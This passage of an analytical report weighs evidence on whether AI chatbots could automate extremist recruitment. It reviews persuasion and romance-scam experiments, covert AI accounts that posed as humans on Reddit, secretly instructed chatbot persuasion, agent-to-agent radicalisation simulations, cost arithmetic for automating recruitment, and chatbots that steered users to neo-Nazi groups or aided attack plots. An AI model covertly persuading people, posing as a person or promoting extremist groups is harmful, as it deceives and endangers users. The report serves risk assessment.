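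Random conversations would therefore be mostly wasted. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of a million are within ten points of taking an interest in a group. If a chatbot talked to everyone and moved each person by ten points, only those 1,000 would become interested. The group would do almost as well by talking only to them, if it could find them or if they came looking for it.

Averages also hide people who move a long way. In the first conspiracy experiment, 7% of those who heard arguments for their theory moved at least 40 points towards it, enough to take someone from doubt to near-certainty. Some of this is noise, since people don't give exactly the same answer each time they are asked. These participants had also chosen a theory they already half believed, so there is no reason to expect 7% of people who find neo-Nazism repellent to make the same jump.

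Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. This is little help in predicting who is vulnerable to extremism, because participants discussed topics ranging from Area 51 to the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the results suggest that experience with chatbots may offer some protection.

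### A week of friendship

Persuasion experiments usually last less than 15 minutes, while a recruiter's friendship can last for months. The closest measured parallel is the romance scam, particularly romance-baiting, which leads the victim into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run these schemes from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI could do the workers' job. They asked volunteers to text with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days, as part of a study of how people form relationships online. They told the volunteers that both partners were people, but one was an AI system built on models from 2024 and 2025. Both partners followed the same general plan of friendly, supportive, platonic conversation. On the last day, each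 asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Twenty-two people completed the week. They rated the AI higher for trust than the human partner and sent it far more messages, and one participant described its company as "almost addictive". About 46% installed the app the AI recommended, against 18% for the human's app, but those percentages represent only about ten people and four. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, so some of the gap may come from which kind of app people wanted.

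The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Experienced scammers would probably have done better, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. A committed recruiter such as Wanndy might have too. The experiment shows that an AI can sustain a convincing friendship for a week and use it to get a small favour, but it is weak evidence that an AI does this better than a skilled person.

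As in grooming, the contact is private and daily, the friend is partly invented, and the request comes only after the friendship has formed. Alex's relationship with Faisal went through similar stages.

The comparison with recruitment fails in other respects. The researchers introduced the partners, so neither had to make a credible first contact. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas a recruiter's target can stop replying. The experiment lasted only a week, while IS supporters spent six months on Alex, and none of the volunteers had to accept a cause. Most importantly, installing an app is free and legal.

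The way scammers use AI suggests where it stops being useful. From 2022 to 2025, researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds. In one compound division, about 87% of the staff found victims and built trust, and a small senior group then took over to extract the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described an AI that conducted the whole courtship. They regarded the last stage as too delicate to hand over to AI, because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

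An extremist group could divide the work in the same way, with a bot befriending people and a human planner taking over when someone was ready to act. But the planner would still have to vet anyone he introduced to other members, whereas a scammer doesn't need to vet a victim.

### Hidden machines

The scam experiment worked only because participants thought they were talking to a person. Knowing that they are talking to an AI may not make people much harder to persuade with arguments. People in Lin's election experiments knew and still changed their minds, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. That knowledge may matter a great deal for friendship, but Gressel and colleagues measured trust before they told participants the truth, so their scores can't show whether any of that trust would have survived.

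In April 2025 the moderators of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had run undisclosed AI accounts there. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the AI accounts received more than 100. The researchers' draft paper reported that the accounts succeeded three to six times as often as ordinary commenters.

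This is the closest any experiment has come to covert persuasion of real people who had not volunteered for a study. It also bears on Yeo's doubt that AI could make credible first contact, because the accounts approached strangers and passed for human for months. But the forum made this unusually easy, because its users had asked for strangers to argue with them and could award a delta in a few seconds. A delta also doesn't show that the change of mind lasted. According to the researchers, a person checked each comment before posting it, so the accounts were not fully automatic. The paper was never peer reviewed because the researchers withdrew it.

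The experiment drew severe ethical objections because the forum's users had not consented to it and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators replied that people came to the forum to talk to other people. Some users had discussed painful subjects with an AI they believed was a person who had suffered similarly. The university warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

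A later experiment tested hidden persuasion over a longer period, with people who had agreed to take part. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

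Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. A shift of 0.36 would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 64% of it, and a shift of 0.034 to above about 51%. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, hidden persuasion changed the answers of about 1 person in 100, and the open conversation changed those of about 21 in 100.

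The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it do so, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage talk about the economy. When it did raise the subject, it typically used about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances were no more persuaded. Users were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

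These results count against the fear that someone could secretly instruct a popular assistant to radicalise its users. If eight weeks of hints barely changed people's views on a policy that most had not thought much about, hints about race war would probably have less effect and alarm more people. But someone who goes to a chatbot already curious about an extremist movement gives it every opening to discuss the movement with them, as Alex did with people on Twitter. Her conversations were much more like this experiment's open condition than its hidden one, except that they went on for months.

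### Machines that radicalise machines

Some researchers avoid the ethical problem by having AI play both the persuader and the person being persuaded. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a small open-weight model from Meta play a character and another copy try to make the character's beliefs more extreme. They based 3,309 characters on real respondents to an American survey. Each conversation ran for 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important its belief was, how much money and time it would give to support the belief, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war for it.

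The targets gave more extreme answers on every question than characters who discussed the same belief neutrally. The effect was stronger when the influencer worked on a belief that already mattered to the character. This fits Hegghammer's idea that recruiters do better with people who need little persuading, but can't confirm it.

The beliefs were harmless. Characters cared about things like the benefits of spending time outdoors, and the beliefs listed as unimportant included the view that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Talking about such topics would make very few people readier for war. The model's answers show how easily a conversation can push a language model's text in one direction, which is quite different from how a person comes to risk his life. Some of the targets answered that they were AI systems with no time or money to give. Seckin and colleagues state that AI agents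 are not models of humans and that their work is not about human vulnerability.

The simulation does show that a small, freely available model can play the influencer in thousands of conversations without human help. But a few influencers confused the supporters of a belief with its opponents and attacked the belief they were meant to promote. A human recruiter would be unlikely to make that mistake, and a target who saw it might well leave.

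### From opinion to action

Most people with radical opinions do not act on them, so experiments that measure only opinions miss the step from opinion to action, which matters most for recruitment.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether conversations with AI lead to action. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their names and email addresses. After about seven minutes of conversation, they were more likely to sign than people who had discussed something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

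Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the researchers found no link between the effect on opinions and the effect on petition signing. In the second experiment, conversations full of facts were among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight approaches at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

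A chatbot that can't turn an ordinary person into an extremist might still incite an existing sympathiser to act, which is closer to what happened with Jaswant Singh Chail. But signing a petition is legal and takes a minute or two, so doing it because a chatbot asked is very weak evidence that someone would travel to a war zone or attack strangers.

Giving away money is a little harder, and the effect on donations was also large but short-lived. In the last of their experiments on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The participants were also giving up money they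 had only just received.

A risk to reputation seems to hold people back more. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The three models that argued for the theories had raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people willing to post in support of their theory rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People who hesitate to post in support of a conspiracy theory about aliens have far stronger reasons to hesitate before doing something that could send them to prison.

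That reluctance is evidence about most people, but recruits are not typical. Some are drawn by the danger, and a young man who wants to fight may find a dangerous act more attractive than a petition. None of these experiments included enough such people to support conclusions about them, and researchers would have had to turn away any who volunteered.

An experiment on recruitment itself would have to correct this, and it could not do so ethically. If participants knew the recruiter was fake, they would have no reason to fear arrest or betrayal, so the experiment would leave out the distrust that Hegghammer thinks matters most. If they didn't know, the researchers would be trying to make them dangerous without their consent. The ChangeMyView experiment caused anger with a much milder deception. A conversation afterwards might correct a false belief, as in the conspiracy experiments, but the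 researchers could not be sure it had worked on everyone, and a failure would also endanger people outside the experiment.

An experiment large enough to detect whether chatbots recruit people to extremist groups would itself produce recruits if they do. Suppose one person in 10,000 would join an extremist group within a year anyway, and talking to a chatbot doubled that risk. Researchers would need about 235,000 people talking to the chatbot, and as many in a comparison group, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would then produce about 24 extra recruits. It could be smaller if the participants already sympathised with a group. If one in 100 of them would join anyway and the chatbot again doubled the risk, about 2,300 people on each side would be enough, but the chatbot would still recruit about 23 people who would otherwise have stayed out.

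## What automation does to the cost of a recruit

A chatbot that takes over a recruiter's conversations saves a group the hours its recruiters spent talking, but not what it spends on finding and vetting people. Nobody has published what an extremist group spends on each recruit. We can still use simple arithmetic to see which costs matter, and we can take real prices for some of them from studies of scams, propaganda and election campaigns.

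### Recruits as a product of steps

A group loses people at every step, so the number of recruits is a product:

*recruits = people contacted × share who reply × share who stay × share who pass vetting × share who act*

Suppose a group contacts 10,000 people and 100 reply. Ten of those stay long enough to become candidates, five of the candidates pass vetting, and two of those five become recruits who do something for the group.

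Each step takes money or staff time, and losses at later steps raise the amount spent per recruit on earlier ones. A group that sends 10,000 first messages at 10 cents each and gains two recruits spends $1,000 on messages, or $500 per recruit. If it vets ten candidates for 15 hours each to find those two, it spends 150 hours on vetting, or 75 hours per recruit. A bot that kept twice as many people talking would double the number of recruits only if the group could find another 150 hours for vetting.

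### The work that stays human

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that six recruiters each work 30 hours a week, or 180 hours in total. Each candidate takes 45 hours, of which 30 go to conversation, including time lost on people who drift away, and 15 go to vetting and handover to other members. The group can therefore handle four candidates a week. If AI takes over all the conversation, people still spend 15 hours on each candidate, and the group can handle 12 a week.

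Output can rise by at most a factor of 1/s, where s is the share of the original work that people still do. Here s is 15/45, or one third, so output can at most triple. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster part can speed up a whole machine. A more persuasive chatbot would not raise the limit, since people would still have to do the same 15 hours of work.

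Automated contact could also make the remaining work harder. If it attracted so many informants and idle callers that vetting took 30 hours per candidate, the group could handle only six a week. At 45 hours, it would be back to four, and the AI would have saved no time.

Romance-baiting scams provide a rough estimate of s. In the compound division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 13% of the staff did everything that came after winning the victim's trust. If s were 0.13, output could rise almost eightfold. But the 13% is a share of staff rather than hours, and those people also ran the technology and laundered the money, work that may not grow in proportion to the number of victims.

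The scammers had not come close to that ceiling. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to AI models. A few compounds were testing partial automation, with one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. An extremist group doesn't pay its volunteers much either, but it can't force more people to work for it, so it has a stronger reason than a scam syndicate to save their time.

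A group that only wants to incite people to attack alone can skip vetting. Suppose a recruiter spends six minutes on each target and AI does the other 30 hours of work. The human share of the work, s, falls to 1/300, so six recruiters could handle 1,800 people a week instead of six. The group would probably run out of people willing to talk to it long before reaching that number.

### The price of a first reply

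A group that approaches strangers online needs accounts, and platforms remove some of them. If an account costs k and each first message has a chance p of getting it removed, the account lasts 1/p messages on average, so each message costs k × p. With an illustrative k of $5, a message costs 10 cents if p is 2% and $1 if p is 20%. If one person replies for every hundred messages, a reply costs $10 in the first case and $100 in the second.

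The table shows how much the answer depends on k. Two of the three prices come from studies of real markets, and the $5 is invented. The removal and reply rates are all illustrative.

| Cost of an account (k) | Cost of a reply if p is 2% | Cost of a reply if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.20 | $2 |
| $5 | $10 | $100 |
| $70 | $140 | $1,400 |

The lowest price is for passing a platform's phone check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge for this on more than 500 sites. According to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), the average was about 10 cents for X and Instagram but just over $1 for WhatsApp. Verification doesn't give an account a history or friends, however, so a stranger using one is not a very credible first contact. The highest price, which is nearer the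 cost of a believable person, is the $70 to $100 that scam compounds paid for the identity documents behind a profile.

Even a correct price can mislead, because several accounts can share one phone number. *Identity Amortization* (2026) cites an older study of Google accounts in which 58% of the abusive accounts belonged to clusters of five or more on the same number. If five accounts shared a $5 expense, k would be $1. But a platform that noticed the link might remove all five at once, which would raise p.

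The removal rate is harder to estimate. At a p of 2%, half of a group's accounts would be gone after about 34 messages, and at 20% after about three. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, buys fake engagement every year to see how platforms respond. In its sixth annual test, X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions it had identified. The test involved purchased activity on public posts, not private approaches to strangers, so it can't show which value of p is more realistic.

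Suppose the group has $1,000 a week for first messages, and its six recruiters have time for four candidates a week without AI. If each reply costs $10, the group gets 100 replies and, if a tenth of those people stay, ten candidates. That is more than the recruiters can handle, so automating the conversations would help. If each reply costs $100, the group gets only one candidate a week, and the recruiters would have no use for the hours AI saved.

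Incitement through 1,800 conversations a week would take 180,000 first messages, which would cost $18,000 or $180,000 a week. Even a group whose bots could make credible first contact would have to keep paying for it.

These costs apply only when the group approaches people first. A bot that waited for people like Alex to find it would avoid most of these costs, but some of those people would have found human company without it.

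### What conversation costs in other fields

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, election researchers Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Facebook-style social media advertisements and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including about 5 cents for the AI. In their survey experiments, about five more people in every hundred still supported the chatbot's position a month later. On that basis, each persuaded voter cost $74, and would have cost about $73 if the AI had been free.

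Offering people $1 to talk brought the cost per persuaded voter down to $53, and recruiting them from a paid survey panel brought it to $48. The researchers estimated $100 for ordinary video advertising, but in making this comparison they assumed that the chatbot keeps all of its experimental effect in real life and that advertisements keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, a voter persuaded by advertising would cost about $7, making the chatbot seven to ten times as expensive.

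The paid advertisement reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least twice, fewer than one for every 100 people reached. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing it to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. An invitation from an extremist would presumably do worse with the general public, though it might do better with people who already sympathised.

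The AI's price of 5 cents was for a short chat in which the chatbot typically wrote five messages. Someone like Alex, who spent seven hours a day talking to IS supporters, would need far more messages. A hundred such chats a day for six months would cost about $900. Her human friends spent at least 2,000 hours talking to her, which would be worth about $69,000 at the average American wage. A group that gave the same attention to 1,000 curious people would pay $900,000 for the bot, and even if prices had since fallen by 90%, it would pay $90,000.

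The same economics applied earlier to propaganda writing. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used reported wages and quotas at Russian troll farms to estimate that a short human-written post cost 44 cents on average. Generating a post with AI cost at most 2.4 cents even at 2023 prices, but Musser expected most operators to have a person check each one. Using AI this way saves money roughly when the person can check posts more than 1/u times as fast as they can write them, where u is the share of the AI's posts that are usable. For someone who checks posts four times as fast as they write them, more than about one in four must be usable.

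On average across 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, AI became worthwhile when about 25% of its posts were usable. A highly reliable model could cut the cost per post by up to 70%, so the same money would produce a little over three times as many posts. Checking the posts made up most of the remaining cost, so cheaper AI would have made little difference. Musser modelled only the cost of producing posts, and noted that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more.

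A group could supervise its recruiting bots in the same way. If checking messages took a quarter of the time that writing them had, the 30 hours of conversation per candidate would become 7.5 hours of checking. With 15 hours of vetting, each candidate would take 22.5 hours, and the six recruiters could handle eight a week instead of the 12 they could handle without checking. A cautious group might still choose to check, because a single bad message can matter more in a friendship than in a stream of public posts.

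Automation saves much more of a person's time when the task ends early. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of writing deceptive emails tailored to each recipient. An expert spent 30 minutes on each email, including research on the recipient, while the AI system needed one minute of a person's time. Both got 54% of recipients to click on the link. By this measure s is 1/30, but the study left out the time needed to turn a click into money. Most of a recruiter's work comes after someone first replies.

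Building the system took about 260 hours, which Heiding and colleagues valued at $16,120. With time valued at the average global wage and about one click in 43 bringing in money, each email earned about $1.63 after costs, so the system had to reach 9,878 people to pay for itself. If fewer clicks brought in money, it had to reach 45,860. A small extremist group may never contact that many people, but it saves much more time on each one. If it saved 30 hours per candidate, it would recover 260 hours of development after nine candidates. A system that could keep up friendships for months might take longer to build, and somebody in the group would need the skill to build it.

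### Why many possible attacks do not pay

Cybersecurity researchers face a similar puzzle, in that most internet users take few precautions, yet most escape serious harm. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains this by the attacker's costs. It distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. The money that sends spam to 350 million people would pay for an hour's attention to each of 386 people. Broadcast propaganda is scalable, while the months that IS supporters spent on Alex were highly targeted.

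A chatbot makes recruitment more scalable, but not fully scalable. If every first message costs k × p, reaching twice as many people costs twice as much, even if k × p is small. Large campaigns are also easier to notice. In a later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley points out that attacks on millions of people alert defenders and attract competitors. If a recruiting campaign grew large enough to raise p from 2% to 20%, each reply would cost ten times as much.

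Large-scale attacks also have to be worthwhile on average. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley give the example of guessing a bank customer's password from their dog's name. This might occasionally work, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information was worth. A striking case such as Alex's can mislead in the same way, because it shows that recruitment is possible but not what it cost to try everyone else.

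Herley (2012) shows in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that targeting everyone is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C), where G is the net gain from a success, C is the loss on a failure and d is the share of people who would succumb. Suppose a group values each recruit at a net $9,900 and loses $100 of recruiters' time on each failure. More than one person in 100 must then be a potential recruit. If AI cuts the loss to $1, about one in 9,900 is enough.

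This is a good economic argument for the labour view. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) made a similar one about fraud in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, arguing that the labour of persuading people limits scammers more than a lack of replies does, and that AI would let one person run thousands of scams at once. But the $1 covers only the conversation. If one failure in ten reached vetting and wasted 15 hours of a member's time, the average failure would take up an hour and a half, and the group would again need to be selective.

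Selecting people in advance is difficult when potential recruits are rare. Herley compares this to breast cancer screening, which, after decades of work and millions of examples, detects about 94% of cancers and wrongly flags about 6.5% of healthy women. If software could identify potential recruits that accurately and one person in 10,000 was a potential recruit, only about one in 690 of the people it flagged would be a potential recruit. Extremist groups also have few past recruits to learn from. This counts against the idea, which Millar and Hall both discuss, that profiling would let recruiters concentrate on the most promising people.

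Scammers spend less time on people who will never pay by letting targets select themselves. Herley argues in "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" that an absurd story about West African riches puts off sceptics. A friendly, patient chatbot might instead attract people who only want company. They would cost the recruiter little while they were talking to the bot, but more if they reached a human vetter.

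All these calculations assume that the attacker wants money. An extremist group may accept losses that would bankrupt a scammer, which is why Heiding and colleagues left ideological attackers out of their model. But the group is still limited by its budget and its members' time.

### How far each view moves the answer

The three views change different numbers in the example of six recruiters who could handle four candidates a week without AI. The table assumes enough candidates are available.

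| View | What changes | Candidates a week |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters are scarce | AI holds all the conversations | 12 |
| Recruiters are scarce | AI writes and people check every message | 8 |
| Trust is scarce | AI holds the conversations, but vetting takes twice as long | 6 |
| Trust is scarce | AI holds the conversations, but vetting takes three times as long | 4 |
| No recruiter is needed | The group does no work | None for the group |

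Automation would make even less difference under a stricter version of the trust view. If the group admitted only people a member could vouch for, and its members could vouch for two new people a month, it would admit at most two a month however capable its software was.

Under the third view, changing k, p or s would make no difference, because the group doesn't contact anyone.

The labour and trust views differ by at most a factor of three in this table, while raising p from 2% to 20% has a tenfold effect. If contact yields only one candidate a week, every row that involves a recruiter falls to one. The difference between the two views therefore matters most where people come to the group unprompted, or where platforms are slow to remove its accounts.

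A group that incites people who seek out its bot doesn't need to vet them and avoids most of the cost of first contact. The number of attacks is then limited by how many people come looking and would act. If 1,000 people a year found such a bot and it led one in 1,000 to attack, there would be one extra attack a year. More recruiters or a cheaper model would not change that number, but a bot that was better at moving people to act could.

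## What extremists have deployed so far

To automate one-to-one recruitment, an extremist group would need a system that talks with possible recruits, and the group would have to run it to recruit them. As of late 2026, the well-documented cases meet one of these conditions but not both. The table lists them in rough order, with those closest to one-to-one recruitment at the bottom.

| Use of AI | Does it talk with possible recruits? | Do extremists run it? | Recruits traced to it |
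|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, fake recordings, images and video | No | Yes | No named person |
| Boko Haram's AI units | No | Yes | None reported |
| Ordinary chatbots in attack plots | With people already planning violence | No | Not examined |
| Extremist characters on companion platforms | Yes, if a user opens them | Usually unknown | None named |
| Gab's chatbots | Yes, if a user opens them | A far-right company does | None named |
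| "Recruitment bots" that experts mentioned in a Google-led study | Yes, by their account | Some, by their account | None named |

### Propaganda and calls to use AI

IS and its supporters have used AI mainly for broadcast propaganda. Klepper (2025) reports in the Associated Press story *Making nightmares into reality* that IS has made fake recordings of its leaders reciting scripture and used AI to translate messages quickly. IS has also used artificial newsreaders to present its broadcasts in several languages, according to *When AI Agents Recruit*.

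News reports often call extremists' AI-made propaganda recruitment. After a 2024 attack on a Russian concert hall, which an IS affiliate claimed, AI-made videos circulated that Klepper describes as seeking new recruits. Such videos may well win people over, but they can't reply to viewers, and Klepper doesn't name anyone who joined after watching one.

The same story reports a November 2025 post on a pro-IS group's website. Its writer urged supporters, in English, to make AI part of their operations, noting that some intelligence agencies feared AI would help with recruiting, and added, "So make their nightmares into reality." This shows interest, but the writer described no working system and seems to have got the idea from the agencies' warnings. Klepper doesn't say whether the writer held any position in IS or whether anyone followed the advice.

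Some groups have offered training as well as encouragement. In February 2024 a group affiliated with al-Qaeda announced online AI workshops, and it later released a guide to using chatbots, according to the German broadcaster DW. US lawmakers heard in 2025 that both IS and al-Qaeda had held training workshops for supporters.

### Training inside Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence of what such training can lead to comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher on technology and terrorism, interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram, some more than once. She published the results in July 2026, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises them.

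Boko Haram has two rival factions, one of which is the IS-aligned Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). Former members of both factions said that outside jihadist contacts had trained them to use AI. Foreign operatives visited ISWAP repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, and 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, and IS-linked contacts outside Nigeria helped with accounts and paid subscriptions.

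Both factions also set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or a unit member, who consulted a chatbot and sent back an answer. The questions were about weapons, tactics, security and what had gone wrong in earlier attacks. HSToday doesn't mention recruitment among the uses, and the units the interviewees described served commanders rather than outsiders.

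The way the factions organised their units is still relevant to recruitment. A unit with several trained members and shared accounts can carry on when a member dies, so a group that ran its recruiting conversations this way would lose less than IS did when airstrikes killed Hussain and Wanndy. But Boko Haram needed foreign trainers, equipment and money to build its units, and a neo-Nazi working with two friends doesn't have that support.

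Juelich relied on the memories of a fairly small number of former members and did not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities. But her evidence is strong enough to show that an armed group can adopt AI in an organised way.

### Chatbots in attack plots

ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (October 2026) covers people who used chatbots to prepare violence. It identifies at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analyses twelve plots in which chatbots gave support. It opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026, who police allege used AI in possibly planning a school attack.

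In his 2025 report, Jonathan Hall, then the UK's terrorism law reviewer, knew of only one case worldwide, Jaswant Singh Chail's, in which a chatbot seemed to have discussed attack planning. By December 2025, Allen could list five more from that year, including the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and a stabbing at a school in Finland. Some of this increase is to be expected now that so many people use chatbots for other purposes.

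ICCT's count can't show whether chatbots recruit anyone, because the researchers chose cases for their operational use of AI and deliberately left out propaganda. Someone a chatbot had drawn into extremism would appear in the data only if he later used a chatbot in a plot. The cases are closer to Varga's idea of AI as an instrument, since the plotter typically already has a purpose when he turns to the chatbot.

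### Extremist characters on companion platforms

Users can talk with chatbot characters that speak as extremists, a kind of conversation mostly missing from the plots ICCT describes. Hall tried some of these characters on Character.ai and wrote about them at the start of 2024. Firstpost's *UK terror law watchdog calls for law to prevent 'untouchable' AI chatbots* reported that one posed as a senior IS leader and tried to recruit him. Hall also made a short-lived Osama bin Laden character, which readily professed extremist beliefs.

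The IS character did roughly what a recruiter does in conversation, but there is no sign that anyone in IS was behind it. A user who accepted its invitation would have had nobody to meet and no way to travel. Allen thinks its creator probably made it as satire or to shock. Hall similarly describes such chatbots as "presented as fun and satirical models", though he found that they would promote terrorism.

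These characters varied widely in Allen's own conversations with them in 2025. The Evola character behaved most like a recruiter, steering him towards a real neo-Nazi group. Another, based on far-right "Save Europe" memes, endorsed several groups and praised a neo-Nazi one, but rejected violence. A third had a username adapted from the Christchurch mosque attacker's name. When Allen asked about the username, the character claimed to be a thermal camera from the future.

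Allen probably couldn't tell whether real extremists had made any of the characters, because a joker and a committed neo-Nazi could write the same description for a character and get similar replies from it. He also tried only a few characters, so his article can't show how many exist or how many people talk to them.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further, warning that extremists are becoming more adept at building their worldview into chatbots on poorly moderated sites. Its only example is Chail, who created his own chatbot on a commercial app. His case supports a warning about companion chatbots, but not the claim that extremists are getting better at building chatbots to promote their views.

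The girl in Singapore who made her pledge to an "ISIS chatbot" is probably the closest example of someone recruited by a chatbot, although propaganda had already convinced her. Her pledge would count as automated recruitment only if IS or its supporters had set up the chatbot for that purpose.

### Gab's chatbots

The far-right social network Gab developed Arya and several other chatbots itself, so there is less doubt about their maker's outlook. Hall suggests that the makers of an earlier Gab model, "Based AI", may have created it by removing another model's restrictions.

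Arya had by far the worst scores in ISD's tests of ten chatbots, and it often directed users to fringe or extremist groups. This comes close to what a finder or a friend does, but Gab offers Arya to the public as a product and doesn't vet users for admission to a group. Users also have to start the conversation, and many who do are presumably Gab users who already share much of its outlook. Neither Hall nor Allen connects any recruit or attacker with a Gab chatbot.

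Gab's Arya still shows that a small organisation with a political purpose can run a chatbot that argues for its views and offer it openly for a long time. Gab can do this because it is a legal company with its own website. A banned group would have to hide its identity from hosting companies while making its bot easy for sympathisers to find.

### Do recruitment bots already exist?

In *When AI Agents Recruit* (July 2026), Yeo writes that there is "currently no evidence of the organised use of chatbots for radicalisation". Three months earlier, however, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues had reported in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) that participants in their study said that violent extremist recruitment bots "currently exist" and that malign actors operate some of them.

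Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, held five workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, each lasting about six hours and covering a different kind of online harm. The 43 participants were experts from industry, universities and civil society, and eight of them attended the violent extremism workshop in London. The researchers taught participants the basics of generative AI before asking how attackers might use it.

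Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Kelley and colleagues' definition of recruitment bots includes both bots that malign actors operate and "inadvertent ones" that encourage a user's harmful decisions because they are too agreeable. The only participant they quote on the subject describes the inadvertent kind, chatbots that weren't built to radicalise anyone but had supported users who wanted to carry out an attack. Yeo accepts that this happens and discusses Chail as an example, but he doesn't count it as organised use. It also isn't recruitment in the ordinary sense, because no group is involved.

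The remaining bots are those that malign actors are supposed to operate. An expert who had seen the IS character that Hall tested, or one like the Evola character, might reasonably call it a recruitment bot because it invited users to join something, while Yeo could see no organisation behind the same character. Hall's tests were reported in the British press shortly before the workshops began, so some of the experts in London may have had them in mind, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

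The experts may also have known things that Yeo didn't, since people who work for platforms or with the police see accounts and investigations that never become public, and often can't describe them. But the claim about malign actors takes up part of one sentence in the paper. Kelley and colleagues don't report how many participants made it, which groups the bots belonged to, what the bots did, or whether anyone joined as a result. They acknowledge that they had only one set of experts for each subject and the workshop format may have influenced what people said.

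If extremists were running recruitment bots by January 2025, as the experts claimed, one might expect a documented example in the following year and a half. Yet Hall wrote in July 2025 that he was unaware of any chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, Allen found scant evidence of one in December 2025, and Yeo found no organised use in 2026. None of them can rule out a secret bot, but all three were writing about this subject and had good reason to mention an example. Their findings also count somewhat against the claim in Kelley's study, which is best treated as a lead that nobody has publicly confirmed.

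### Why extremists lag behind scammers and states

Marcus Fowler, a former CIA officer who now runs a security company, told the Associated Press that extremist groups lag behind China, Russia and Iran and that the more sophisticated uses of AI are still "aspirational" for them. States have more money and staff and can sustain operations for years. But their influence campaigns mostly try to change what large numbers of people read, so they are a better guide to what extremists could do with broadcast propaganda than to whether a bot could recruit someone.

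Scams are the closer comparison. Participants in Kelley and colleagues' study described how one scammer can now oversee dashboards of chatbots that message many people, where before he would have written to a few himself. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed, however, said AI helped with the messages but did not conduct a whole courtship. If criminal syndicates with a strong profit motive had gone no further, it isn't surprising that extremists haven't either.

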